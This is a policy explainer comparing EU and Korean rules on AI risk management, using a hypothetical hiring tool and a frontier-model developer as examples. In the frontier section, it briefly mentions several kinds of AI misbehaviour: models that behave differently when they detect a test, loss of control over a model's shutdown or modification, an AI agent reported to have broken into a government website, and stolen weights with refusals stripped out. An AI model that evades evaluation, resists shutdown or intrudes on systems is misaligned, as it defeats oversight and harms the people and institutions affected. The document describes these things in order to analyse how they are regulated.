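Some risks of a hiring tool are known because other hiring tools have already caused them, and others are foreseeable from the design. For example, the Korean guideline includes a sample safety file for a fictional hiring product whose training data is 65% male and 35% female. From that imbalance, a reader can foresee that the product may judge women less accurately, even if no woman has complained yet.

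A starts from the tool's intended purpose and then has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Act defines this as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Suppose A sells the tool to help recruiters decide which applications to read first. Some customers will set a cut-off score and never open the applications below it. Others will use the tool to hire warehouse staff, although A tested it on office jobs. A intended neither use but could reasonably have foreseen both.

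Article 9 probably requires A to take measures against the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of intended use, although the drafting is slightly awkward. A must *identify* risks in intended use, and *estimate* risks both in intended use and under foreseeable misuse. The article then requires measures against the identified risks, which read literally would leave out misuse. But a later paragraph refers to all the risks that A has identified and evaluated, and there would be little point in estimating the risk of misuse and then doing nothing about it.

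Article 9 limits A's duty to risks that A can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's design or development, or by providing adequate technical information. If a manager at C dislikes applicants from a certain town and ignores the tool's scores, no redesign will help, so the risk is outside A's duty. If recruiters reject people because the tool shows a low score in red with no reasons, A can change the screen. The limit is harder to apply when many employers buy the same tool, because an applicant it misjudges may be rejected by all of them, although each employer sees only one rejection. A could reduce this risk by making the tool more accurate, but it does not control how many employers rely on a single vendor.

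A must also consider whether the tool is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. Minors may be affected if customers use the tool to select apprentices. For most jobs, disabled applicants are probably the bigger concern, for instance if the tool scores recorded interviews and its speech recognition works poorly for people who stammer. The duty is only to "give consideration" to such effects. Small groups are also hard to test. If a test includes 40 disabled applicants and the tool wrongly rejects five, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 27%. A would need to recruit more disabled testers, or examine individual cases closely, before drawing conclusions. The Korean guideline has no separate item on children, but it requires operators to identify which groups an AI system benefits or harms and to analyse whether the benefits and risks are unevenly distributed.

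Plans often go wrong at this stage because the list of risks is generic. The guideline's example for the identification step is an OECD list for generative AI, which includes convincing but false output, intellectual property infringement, labour market changes, energy use, bias and privacy. A could easily copy this list into its plan. Almost every entry is a real problem for some AI product, but an engineer cannot tell from the word "bias" what to measure or change. A more useful entry would be that the tool gives lower scores to people with gaps in their employment, and so wrongly rejects qualified applicants more often if they took time off to care for children. A can test that claim, and if it is true, the remedy is fairly obvious.

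### Design first, then controls, then instructions

Article 9 ranks the ways of reducing a risk. A must first eliminate or reduce the risk through design and development, as far as technically feasible. For risks it cannot eliminate, A must add mitigation and control measures where appropriate. It must also give deployers the information they need and, where appropriate, training. When choosing measures, A must consider the technical knowledge and experience it can expect of the deployer, and the setting in which the deployer will probably use the tool.

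In the employment-gap example, the design measure is to stop the tool from using gaps as a sign of poor performance and to check that it does not infer them from other data, such as graduation dates. A control measure is to have a recruiter review the rejections. The information measure is a page in the manual that warns about the problem. The page is by far the cheapest of the three, so without the ranking many vendors would start there. But a warning protects D only if someone at C reads it and acts on it.

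A has to take into account how the measures can affect each other. To check for ethnic bias, A may need data on applicants' ethnic origin, which creates a privacy risk. Simplifying a model so that recruiters can follow its reasoning may make it less accurate.

Under the Korean guideline, an operator can remove, mitigate, monitor or accept a risk, and the guideline does not rank these options. "Monitoring" includes sharing the risk with others through contracts or insurance, and "acceptance" means knowingly leaving a minor risk in place to pursue an opportunity, such as launching a product. Insurance would pay for A's losses if an applicant sued, but D would still not have the job. Article 9 does not mention insurance, and insurance would not count as any of its three kinds of measure.

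The sample safety file shows what can happen when a company relies on instructions. The fictional product reviews CVs, conducts interviews and makes the final hiring decision automatically, but its user guide forbids customers to reject anyone solely on its output. A customer who uses the product as its makers describe it will regularly break that rule. Under Article 9, this would be a foreseeable problem that the provider should remove from the design, for instance by making the software hold each rejection until a person has looked at it.

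Technical feasibility depends partly on who built the model. The guideline has separate advice for companies that use an open-source model instead of developing their own. Because they may not know how the model works inside, they should check its published weaknesses, test it mainly by comparing inputs with outputs, and correct problems with filters or further training. They may also plan for a quick switch to another model. If A's tool runs on an open-source model, A cannot rebuild that model but can still choose a different one. In the EU, that choice is arguably part of "adequate design and development", and A could not easily dismiss a known bias as the model developer's problem.

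### Testing against limits fixed beforehand

A must test the tool before putting it on the market, and during development as appropriate. Article 9 requires A to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance and that suit the tool's purpose. A may also test in real-world conditions under Article 60, which adds safeguards such as the informed consent of the people involved.

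Suppose A collects test applications from 2,000 people whom experienced recruiters have independently judged to be qualified, 1,000 in each of two groups. Before the test, A sets two limits for the whole process, including human review. The two groups' wrongful rejection rates may differ by at most 2 percentage points, and the process may wrongly reject at most 80 of the 2,000 people.

The tool wrongly rejects 80 people in the first group and 140 in the second. A then assumes that human reviewers will reverse half of these errors.

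| | First group | Second group | Gap | Total | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool, no review | 80 | 140 | 6 points | 220 | No |
| Original tool, half reversed | 40 | 70 | 3 points | 110 | No |
| Redesigned tool, no review | 60 | 80 | 2 points | 140 | No |
| Redesigned tool, half reversed | 30 | 40 | 1 point | 70 | Yes |

Review alone does not bring the original tool within either limit, so A redesigns it. The redesigned tool wrongly rejects 60 and 80 people. The same review reduces these numbers to 30 and 40, which meets both limits.

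The result depends heavily on the 50% reversal rate, which is an assumption and not a finding. A can work out how much it matters. If reviewers reverse a share *r* of the errors in both groups, the limits require:

Original tool: 220 × (1 − *r*) ≤ 80 and 6 × (1 − *r*) ≤ 2, so *r* must be at least 67%

Redesigned tool: 140 × (1 − *r*) ≤ 80 and 2 × (1 − *r*) ≤ 2, so *r* must be at least 43%

So the redesigned tool has only a small margin. If reviewers reverse only 40% of the errors, 84 wrongful rejections remain and the tool fails. The reviewers might also be less careful with one group. If they reversed half of the errors in the first group but only a quarter in the second, 30 and 60 wrongful rejections would remain, and the tool would again fail both limits. A therefore has to test the reviewers as well as the software, using methods covered in a later section.

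The choice of metric matters too. Review halves the original tool's gap from 6 points to 3, but a qualified person in the second group is still 1.75 times as likely to be wrongly rejected as one in the first. Review that is equally careful for both groups cannot change that ratio, while the redesign lowers it to 1.33. A company that had limited the ratio instead of the gap would have seen immediately that it needed to change the tool.

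The word "probabilistic" is also important, although Article 9 does not explain it. One sensible reading is that A should state how certain it needs to be that the tool meets a limit. The final gap of 1 point comes from a sample, and its standard error is:

√(0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000) ≈ 0.008, or 0.8 points

The usual 95% margin is about twice that, or 1.6 points either way, so the true gap could be as large as 2.6 points. With a measured gap of 1 point, A would need about 1,800 qualified applicants in each group to be 95% confident that the true gap was below 2 points. Many vendors will not have that much test data, particularly for smaller minorities.

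Choosing the limits after seeing the results defeats the purpose of such a test. Suppose A had tested the original tool with review, seen a 3-point gap and 110 wrongful rejections, and then written down limits of 3 points and 120. Its file would show that the tool had passed on both counts. A could similarly calculate ten fairness metrics and report only the two that came out well. An inspector could not tell either practice from an honest test without evidence of when A chose its metrics and limits, so A benefits from recording the date.

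Korea has no equivalent rule. The guideline covers testing under user protection, where it requires test cases that reflect the technology and its setting, and results that feed into the risk assessment. An appendix compares the legal duties with a longer development guide from the Telecommunications Technology Association. One question in that guide is whether the developer has chosen numerical measures of bias and tracks them. The Ministry's guideline marks this question, and most of the others on bias, as outside the legal duty, on the grounds that such activities are important but too specific to be legal obligations. The sample safety file schedules a monthly fairness check and defines a "safety threshold" as a value that the company sets in advance, but it gives no figure for how far results may differ between groups. A Korean vendor could therefore follow the guideline without calculating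 any numbers like those in the table above.

### Who decides that the remaining risk is acceptable

Article 9 requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable", but it does not state who makes that judgement or by what standard. In practice A makes it, and for a hiring tool the law does not require an outside check before the sale. A has an obvious reason to be lenient, because reducing the risk further costs it money, while the people whom the tool wrongly rejects bear most of the harm.

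*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* was written while the EU institutions were still negotiating. It argues that the Commission's original approach, which required "any" residual risk to be judged acceptable, was unworkable. The article supports amendments from the European Parliament that would make reasonableness and costs and benefits part of that judgement, along with more stakeholder involvement and regulatory guidance. The final law excludes risks that a provider cannot reasonably reduce, and it requires design changes only as far as technically feasible. But it does not apply a reasonableness test to the risk that remains, and Article 9 does not require A to consult applicants or their representatives.

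*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* tries to supply a standard by interpreting "acceptable residual risk" in light of the principles of precaution and proportionality and of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). ALARP comes from British safety law, which requires employers to keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A's redesigned tool leaves 70 wrongful rejections, within the limit of 80, so a fixed limit would allow A to stop there. If another week of engineering would bring the number down to 50, ALARP would require A to do that work.

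The difficulty with ALARP is that A itself would have to estimate how much avoiding a wrongful rejection is worth. A fixed limit is cruder but easier to check. The two can be combined, so that the limit sets the most risk A may ever accept and ALARP gives A a reason to go lower when that takes little money or effort.

There is a decent case for leaving the first judgement to providers, because they know their systems best and no regulator could set sensible limits in advance for every hiring tool, exam grader and credit model. An authority can also examine the judgement later and disagree. European standards may eventually narrow the range of defensible answers. Until then, two vendors with equally accurate tools could set very different limits and both claim to comply.

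A risk that is acceptable under Article 9 may still be unlawful under other rules. If a 1-point gap arises because the tool marks down applicants of a certain ethnic origin, EU equality law prohibits that, whatever limit A has set. If the gap comes from a neutral requirement that affects one group more, the employer may be able to justify the requirement as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A's 2-point limit is therefore a test of quality and does not permit discrimination of up to 2 points.

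Korea's guideline also leaves the judgement to the company but gives more detail on who should make it. It recommends that the people responsible for risk have technical, legal and ethical expertise and be separate from those who plan and develop the AI, though small companies may give the job to existing staff. In the sample safety file, a committee chaired by the chief executive approves the risk policy, and outside experts join its meetings twice a year. The research team identifies and handles the risks of bias in its own models. This arrangement is less independent than the guideline recommends, since the chief executive presumably also has an interest in selling the product. The Enforcement Decree requires operators to publish the main contents of their risk policy and organisation, apart from trade secrets. D could therefore learn which committee is responsible, though perhaps not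 how many wrongful rejections it considers acceptable.

### Whether harm to rights can be scored

Engineers commonly score a risk by combining its severity with its likelihood, and the Korean sample file applies this method to discrimination in hiring. Severity runs from 1 to 5. Each level has a financial condition and a rights condition, and a risk reaches that level if it meets either one.

| Severity | Financial loss (won) | Harm to rights |
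|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 million or more | Large-scale structural discrimination, or a direct effect on decisions to reject |
| 4 | 30 to 100 million | Clear disadvantage to a particular group |
| 3 | 10 to 30 million | Distorted scores or misclassification for some applicants |
| 2 | 3 to 10 million | Errors limited to some questions or some applicants |
| 1 | Under 3 million | Display errors with almost no effect on results |

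Likelihood also runs from 1, for no recorded cases, to 5, for at least one case a week. The company adds the two numbers. A total of 9 or 10 is a critical risk, 8 is high, 7 is a "risk", 5 or 6 is low, and anything less is very low.

Adding the severity and likelihood points works fairly well for financial losses. Each step up the severity scale multiplies the loss by about three, and most steps up the likelihood scale multiply the frequency by three or four, so the total roughly tracks the expected loss (the size of a loss multiplied by how often it happens). The right-hand column has no such structure. Nobody has shown that large-scale discrimination is about three times as bad as clear disadvantage to one group, or that it belongs on the same level as a loss of 100 million won (around $67,000). The top level also has no upper limit, so unfairly rejecting one applicant and unfairly rejecting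 ten thousand can both score 5.

A new product has no recorded cases of harm, so any harm it might cause gets the lowest likelihood score. Structural discrimination would then score 5 + 1 = 6, a "low" risk, the same as a harmless display error that occurs every week. The sample lets a company use the record of similar products instead, and a careful vendor would, because complaints about other hiring tools are relevant evidence. But the score then depends on which products the vendor considers similar.

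The guideline also presents a scoring method that the Telecommunications Technology Association published in 2024 for general-purpose AI. It gives each risk 1 to 3 points for conflict with principles such as human rights, when the harm would appear, and how many people it would affect, then multiplies the three scores, for a maximum of 27. If a harm to individuals gets 1 point for the number of people affected, as the order of the categories suggests, it can score at most 9, however badly it affects them.

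Article 9 explicitly includes fundamental rights in risk management. The argument for leaving them out is that a total score allows small benefits to many people to outweigh a serious wrong to one, whereas a right is supposed to protect a person even when violating it would benefit others. But a company that refused to measure effects on rights would have no way to find most discrimination. D cannot tell from a single rejection letter whether the tool treats one group worse. The pattern shows only in statistics, which courts also rely on in cases of indirect discrimination.

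Counting harms seems more defensible than scoring them. A can report that the process wrongly rejects 40 of 1,000 qualified people in one group and 30 of 1,000 in another. This measures an effect on people's rights without assigning those rights a value or adding them to display errors. The moral judgement remains visible in the limit A chose and the reasons it gave. Some harms, such as humiliation in an automated interview, are hard to count, and A has to describe those in words. The separate assessments of effects on people's rights, discussed later, are better suited to that.

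### After release

Test results describe how the tool performed on one set of applicants on one day. The error rates can change later if C starts hiring for a different kind of job or applicants begin to write their CVs with AI. Suppose that after a year the redesigned tool wrongly rejects 120 people in the second group instead of 80, while everything else stays the same. After review, 60 wrongful rejections remain in that group, against 30 in the first. The gap is 3 points and the total is 90, so the tool now fails both limits, even though A's file still contains a genuine test that it passed. A plan that nobody updates after release will not account for this change.

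Article 72 of the EU Act therefore requires A, as the provider, to have a post-market monitoring system that actively and systematically gathers and analyses data on the tool's performance throughout its life. Article 9 requires A to use this data to look for further risks. Much of the data has to come from C, which must monitor the tool in use and inform A where relevant under Article 26. If C has reason to think that using the tool as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must also inform the authority and suspend use of the tool.

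The most important data for hiring tools is hard to get, because C finds out how well the people it hired perform but never sees the work of the people it rejected. In C's records, a qualified applicant whom the tool rejected looks the same as an unqualified one. If A monitors only complaints and the performance of new staff, the tool may appear to work well while its wrongful rejections increase. A could arrange for C to have experienced recruiters regularly reassess a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the scores. This takes some of C's staff time, and A would do well to put it in the contract.

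Article 73 sets a separate procedure for serious incidents, which include death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must report the incident to the authority of the country where it happened as soon as it establishes a link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before informing the authorities of any changes, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect the search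 for causes.

These rules suit a medical device that injures a patient better than they suit a hiring tool. Unlawful discrimination by A's tool would be a serious incident, but it may not happen at any particular moment. The evidence is a difference between groups that becomes clearer over months, and A has to decide when a suspicious trend has become a reasonable likelihood. Companies that look harder will also find more to report. A could reduce the temptation to wait by deciding in advance how large a gap, in how large a sample, would trigger an investigation.

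Korea's Article 34 contains no duty to report incidents with high-impact AI to the Ministry. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a summary of the September 2025 drafts, describes a risk plan that companies should review regularly and link to monitoring and lessons from incidents. The final guideline keeps this idea. Under it, use operators should update their list of risks with accident reports, complaints and repair records, and all operators should check whether each measure reduced the risk and revise their policy accordingly.

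But A and B have to obtain those records from C, which has no duties under the Ministry's reading of the Act. The decree's rule on sharing information covers only what A gives B. B may request the material it needs, and A must make efforts to cooperate. Whether A learns that its tool has started to reject qualified people in Seoul therefore depends mostly on what its contracts require and on whether C chooses to tell it.

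## Managing the risks of frontier models

Firm A's risk file covers wrongful rejections. But A may have built its tool on a general-purpose model trained by another company, M, and the same model might help someone attack a water company or make a pathogen. Testing the tool on job applicants would never reveal these risks. Both laws therefore put separate duties on the developers of the most capable models. ZDNet Korea reported the EU's reasoning in November 2026, explaining that many services are built on one model, so a problem in it can spread to all of them.

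### What Article 55 requires

Once M's model counts as posing systemic risk, M has four duties under Article 55 of the EU AI Act:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing the model, releasing it or using it
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay
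- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack

Developers of models that were already on the market when these duties began, on 2 August 2025, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The impact may come from the model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. One employer's unfair rejection of D is not a systemic risk, but the same fault in thousands of employers' tools might be if it came from a capability that only the most advanced models have.

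Article 55 is much shorter and, unlike Article 9, does not require M to judge the remaining risk acceptable or to set limits before testing. Both steps appear in the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice.

### The procedure in the Code

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the four duties into ten commitments for companies that sign. The central document is a Safety and Security Framework, in which M describes how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. M must also state who is responsible for what, which levels of risk it will accept, and which safeguards it will need at each level. It must estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached.

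| Stage | What M does under the Act and the Code |
|---|---|
| Within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold | Notifies the Commission |
| Within four weeks of that notice, and at least two weeks before release | Confirms the framework |
| Within five business days of confirming it | Gives the AI Office an unredacted copy |
| During development | Runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance |
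| Before release | Completes a full risk assessment |
| At release | Sends the AI Office a report on the model |
| After release | Monitors the model, reports incidents, and reviews the framework at least every 12 months |

The full assessment has four steps. M identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable, and if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again.

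Four risks are on the list for every model, whatever M thinks of their likelihood:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.** The model might make an attack easier for people who could not otherwise manage one, or make it more destructive.
- **Loss of control.** People might lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model might enable large, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
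- **Harmful manipulation.** Someone might use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make important decisions.

M must also look for other risks, using what it knows about the model, similar models and past incidents. Discrimination in hiring is not one of the four risks, so M would examine it only if this search identified it as a systemic risk. A therefore cannot assume that a model which passed the Code's procedure treats applicants fairly.

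For each risk, M then writes scenarios, and the Code lets M decide how many to write and how detailed to make them. A useful scenario for cyber offence might describe a small group with ordinary programming skills using the model to find a flaw in software that many water companies share. Testers can check whether the model finds such flaws and how much help the group would still need, which they couldn't do if the scenario said only "misuse for cybercrime".

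The analysis starts with evidence gathered without testing the model. Samwald and colleagues list literature reviews, incident databases, checks of the training data for signs of tampering, and forecasts of trends such as computing efficiency. The model is then evaluated, which may involve question sets, simulated tasks, adversarial testing, and experiments that compare what people achieve with and without it. The testers have to make a serious effort to bring out what the model can do, because a model that fails with a crude prompt may succeed with better tools and more attempts, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. M combines all this evidence into a risk estimate and keeps updating it after release.

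### Tiers, margins and the decision to release

The Code calls M's levels of risk "systemic risk tiers". M defines them mainly by the model's measurable capabilities, and at least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. M must also leave a safety margin because tests are imperfect, safeguards can fail, and models improve after release as people learn to use them.

Suppose M's tier for cyber offence is a model that can complete half of a set of 100 realistic intrusion tasks without human help. The new model completes 41. If the 100 tasks are a fair sample of what an attacker might try, the 95% range around that result is:

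41 ± 1.96 × √(0.41 × 0.59 × 100) ≈ 41 ± 10, or 31 to 51

So the model's true ability could already be at the tier. M's testers also had only a few weeks, while attackers will have months and may build better tools. If M had decided beforehand to treat the tier as reached at 35 tasks, it would now have to apply the tier's safeguards before release, such as blocking certain requests and restricting access. Without that margin, M could release the model without them and truthfully report that it had not reached the tier.

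If M finds the risks unacceptable, it must either add safeguards and assess the model again, or restrict, postpone or withdraw the model. This applies to development and internal use as well as to release, because M could still lose control of a model it never sells, or a thief could copy it.

Theft matters because most safeguards are outside the model. Someone who copies M's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) can remove the model's refusals and run it without M's filters. The Code therefore requires M to specify which attackers it intends to keep out, including criminals and insiders, and to choose its security measures accordingly.

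M explains its decision in a model report to the AI Office. The report covers the tests, the safeguards, the reasons for going ahead and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. M normally submits it by the day of release, but may take up to 15 more business days if it is acting in good faith and sends an interim report first. No official has to approve the model, and the AI Office may not receive the full reasoning until customers like A are already using it.

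### Developers who set their own limits

Another developer could set its cyber tier at 70 tasks instead of 50. The same model, with the same score of 41, would then be well below the tier, even with a generous margin, and the developer could release it without the extra safeguards. The Code does not state which number is right. Providers of hiring tools have the same freedom under Article 9, but here an error could hurt people who have never dealt with any of M's customers, and competitors are trying to release first.

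Several safeguards partly address this problem. M must state and justify its criteria, and the AI Office sees the unredacted version. M must also give each revision of the framework a version number and explain what changed and why. It could still move the tier from 50 to 70 just before a release, but it would have to explain the change to the regulator in writing. Samwald and colleagues also expect companies to use state-of-the-art methods in most cases, unless a simpler method conclusively rules out the risk. An unusually lenient developer would therefore stand out against its competitors.

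The practical argument for letting developers propose the limit first is that nobody knows the right number. A regulator that set a limit of 50 tasks in 2025 would have relied on test sets that a good model might exhaust within a year. This is a weaker reason to give developers the final decision. Whether they have it in practice depends largely on whether the AI Office ever rejects a framework. The Office could usefully publish early on the range of limits that companies have chosen, without naming the companies.

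Writing a framework is relatively easy because companies can start from a template. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for an imaginary developer, basing it mainly on the Code and leaving placeholder sections to fill in. METR put it in the public domain, so any company can copy it.

Companies' own frameworks match the Code less closely. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework came out three months before the Code. It has two capability levels, "high" and "critical", and ties safeguards to each, much as the Code does. But it fully tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It puts nuclear and radiological risks in a lower category for further research, and leaves persuasion, which an earlier version tracked, to other company policies. OpenAI has since signed the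 Code, which requires it to assess all four listed risks.

The 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, subject to conditions such as announcing the change publicly. Under the Code, M must judge whether the risks from its own model are acceptable, and a competitor's lack of safeguards has no obvious bearing on that judgement. The competitor's release might show that M's model adds little to an existing danger, but it would not reduce that danger.

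### Outside evaluators

Because M sets the limits and runs the tests, the Code also requires it to have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks before release. M can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one M has already assessed, or if M searched early for evaluators and found nobody suitable. In the second case, M must treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. M passes the evaluators' reports to the AI Office.

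After release, M must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators need the second version because when a model refuses a request, they learn little about what it could do if somebody got around the refusal. M may not retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings, as long as they follow basic rules on responsible disclosure.

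Two arrangements from late 2026 go beyond this in some respects. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees' and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

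The Code does not require external evaluators to work inside the company. An evaluator who has only a few weeks' access to the finished model can measure what it does, but will struggle to learn whether the company ignored an earlier worrying result, which someone with an employee's access might discover. However, Anthropic and OpenAI both chose their evaluators, and OpenAI negotiated the scope with each of them. The Code's rule applies to the evaluation of particular systemic risks, so if an embedded team studied only loss of control, the risk from biological weapons would still lack an outside test. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish than METR, so the METR arrangement does not show how Anthropic treats outside evaluators in general.

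### Reporting incidents

For serious incidents, the Code replaces the Act's "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines. They start when M learns that its model was involved, and M needs only a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm. The table compares these deadlines with Korea's draft rules, discussed below, and two American state laws.

| Rules | Deadlines |
|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
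| Korea's draft notice | 24 hours for a first report; 7 days after that for the initial response; 15 days after the first report for the outcome |
| California | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours |

Under the Code, M then updates an unresolved report every four weeks and sends a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. Samwald and colleagues add that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. They also say that M needs a system for this before an incident happens, because the relevant records are often scattered and may have been overwritten by the time M recognises the incident.

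M may also be unaware of flaws in its model. If a flaw makes A's tool discriminate, M would find out only if employer C told A and A told M.

A recent case in Australia suggests why governments want firm rules. According to ZDNet Korea, the Australian government disclosed that OpenAI told it in September 2026 that an AI agent had broken into a government website. The government considered the information it received inadequate. It has since announced plans for compulsory incident reports and independent assessments, and for a new regulator, but has not yet decided which companies the law would cover or when it would start.

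### Who signed, and what the AI Office can do

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Most of the others are smaller firms that may never train a model large enough for the safety chapter to apply. xAI signed only that chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. The list does not include Meta or any Chinese developer.

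Meta said in July 2025 that it was refusing the Code because the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. xAI objected to the copyright rules in particular. Meta's second complaint has some basis, since Article 55 doesn't mention risk tiers, safety margins or a 15-day deadline. But a company that refuses the Code still has to evaluate its models, mitigate their risks and report incidents, and it must convince the AI Office that its own method is adequate. South Korea's AI Safety Institute (인공지능안전연구소) warns Korean developers in *EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간* (2026) that they may face a heavier burden of proof if they do not use the Code.

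The Commission and the member states' AI Board have assessed the Code as adequate, but adherence to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The signatories have formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently.

For the first year, the AI Office could offer help but could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information and access to models, and order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). 이 and 남 also list investigations and fines among its powers. The EU has also set up a scientific panel of 60 experts, who can alert the Office to a model they think poses a systemic risk.

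There is little public evidence so far of how the Office has used its new powers, partly because companies submit their frameworks and reports in confidence. If the Office told M in September that its cyber tests were too weak, and M improved them, outsiders might never hear about it. They would also hear nothing if the Office had not read the report. The Code requires M to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the public has few ways to tell which of these happened.

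### Korea's Article 32

Korea's rule for frontier AI is much shorter. Article 32, which Park translates in full, has three paragraphs. A covered operator must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the AI's life cycle, set up a risk management system that monitors and responds to safety accidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The Minister must publish the details of how to meet these duties.

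Article 32 shares the main ideas of Article 55 but does not mention adversarial testing, cybersecurity or outside evaluators. It also gives no test for how much risk is too much, so a company could identify a serious risk, reduce it slightly and submit an accurate report of having done so. However, the Korean statute requires every covered operator to submit its results, whereas in the EU the duty to send a full report on each model comes from a voluntary code.

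The Ministry's safety guideline of 22 January 2026 adds some detail. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines on AI*, it advises on which systems and companies Article 32 covers, how to deal with reasonably foreseeable risks, and how to monitor a system continuously. Park calls the guideline's requirements rigorous but also "broad and ambiguous", and wants the Ministry to make them more precise. Unlike the high-impact rules, Article 32 still served its original purpose of protecting the public after the Ministry's rulemaking. Park attributes this to the small number of developers it affects.

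Korea may borrow more of the European procedure. In July 2026 the AI Safety Institute, part of a government-funded research body, published a Korean translation of the Code with notes. The guide is meant partly for companies that sell in Europe, but it also presents the Code as a baseline for Korean laws and guidelines in line with international practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had already suggested in 2025 that the safety chapter might shape what governments elsewhere expect of frontier developers.

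### The draft notice and the objections to it

In the summer of 2026 the Ministry proposed a notice on how to comply with Article 32. Unlike the guideline, the notice would be binding. Most of what is publicly known about the draft comes from an opponent, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. In comments sent to the Ministry on 24 August, BSA (2026) asks it to postpone the notice and rewrite several parts.

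Delaying the draft would leave companies with a legal duty to submit results and no binding explanation of what to submit, because the duties have applied since January. The Act also requires the Minister to issue these details. Issuing them now still has real drawbacks. The Ministry's study group is still reviewing the Act, and BSA, a member of the group, expects it to consider whether training compute is still the right threshold, whether the duties should apply to models or systems, and who should bear them. If the answers change, companies will have built their procedures around rules that no longer exist. The draft also does not explain how it relates to the existing guideline.

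BSA's objection about modified models is stronger. Under the draft, a company that substantially changes an AI system, and so brings it within Article 32, takes on all of the article's duties. The draft does not define a substantial change. It counts all training-related computation towards the threshold, including data preparation and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). A company may leave out computation that did not substantially contribute to performance, but the draft does not define a substantial contribution either.

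Suppose M trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, just under the Korean threshold, and firm A fine-tunes it with another 6 × 10^24:

9.5 × 10^25 + 0.6 × 10^25 = 1.01 × 10^26

The total computing is now over the threshold. If the system also meets the decree's two other conditions, A, which did about 6% of the computing, has to assess risks across the whole life cycle, including M's training, which A never saw. M has no duties under Article 32 because its own model stays below the threshold. Few makers of hiring software will fine-tune on that scale, but a large technology company might.

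BSA proposes limiting A's duties to the risks that A's changes create. A recital of the EU Act takes the same approach to companies that modify general-purpose models. In this example, though, that would leave nobody responsible for the risks from the original training. To cover those risks, the Ministry would also have to require M to share its test results, or give M some duties of its own once it knows that a customer has taken the model over the threshold.

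The draft also leaves unclear whether the duties apply to a model or to each system built with it. BSA prefers applying them to the model, since one language model may run inside hundreds of products and the threshold measures the computing used in training. The Code also applies its duties to the model. But Samwald and colleagues also require developers to consider, as far as they can foresee, the software around the model and the computing power available when it runs. The same model can do more damage with access to a company's email and passwords than in a translation app.

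### What counts as an accident

The draft defines a risk by the likelihood that AI will violate someone's life, physical safety or fundamental rights, and by the potential severity of the harm. A safety accident occurs when an AI failure causes such harm or seriously endangers the public. BSA notes that fundamental rights in the Korean constitution include equality, privacy, choice of occupation and property. If A's tool ran on a covered system and a fault made it reject D because of her sex, the draft, read literally, might require the operator to report that single rejection to the Ministry within 24 hours.

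That would probably flood the Ministry with minor reports. BSA thinks it could also have a worse effect, because companies might assess fewer risks to avoid creating things they would have to report. It proposes counting only specific harms as accidents, such as death, serious injury and major property damage.

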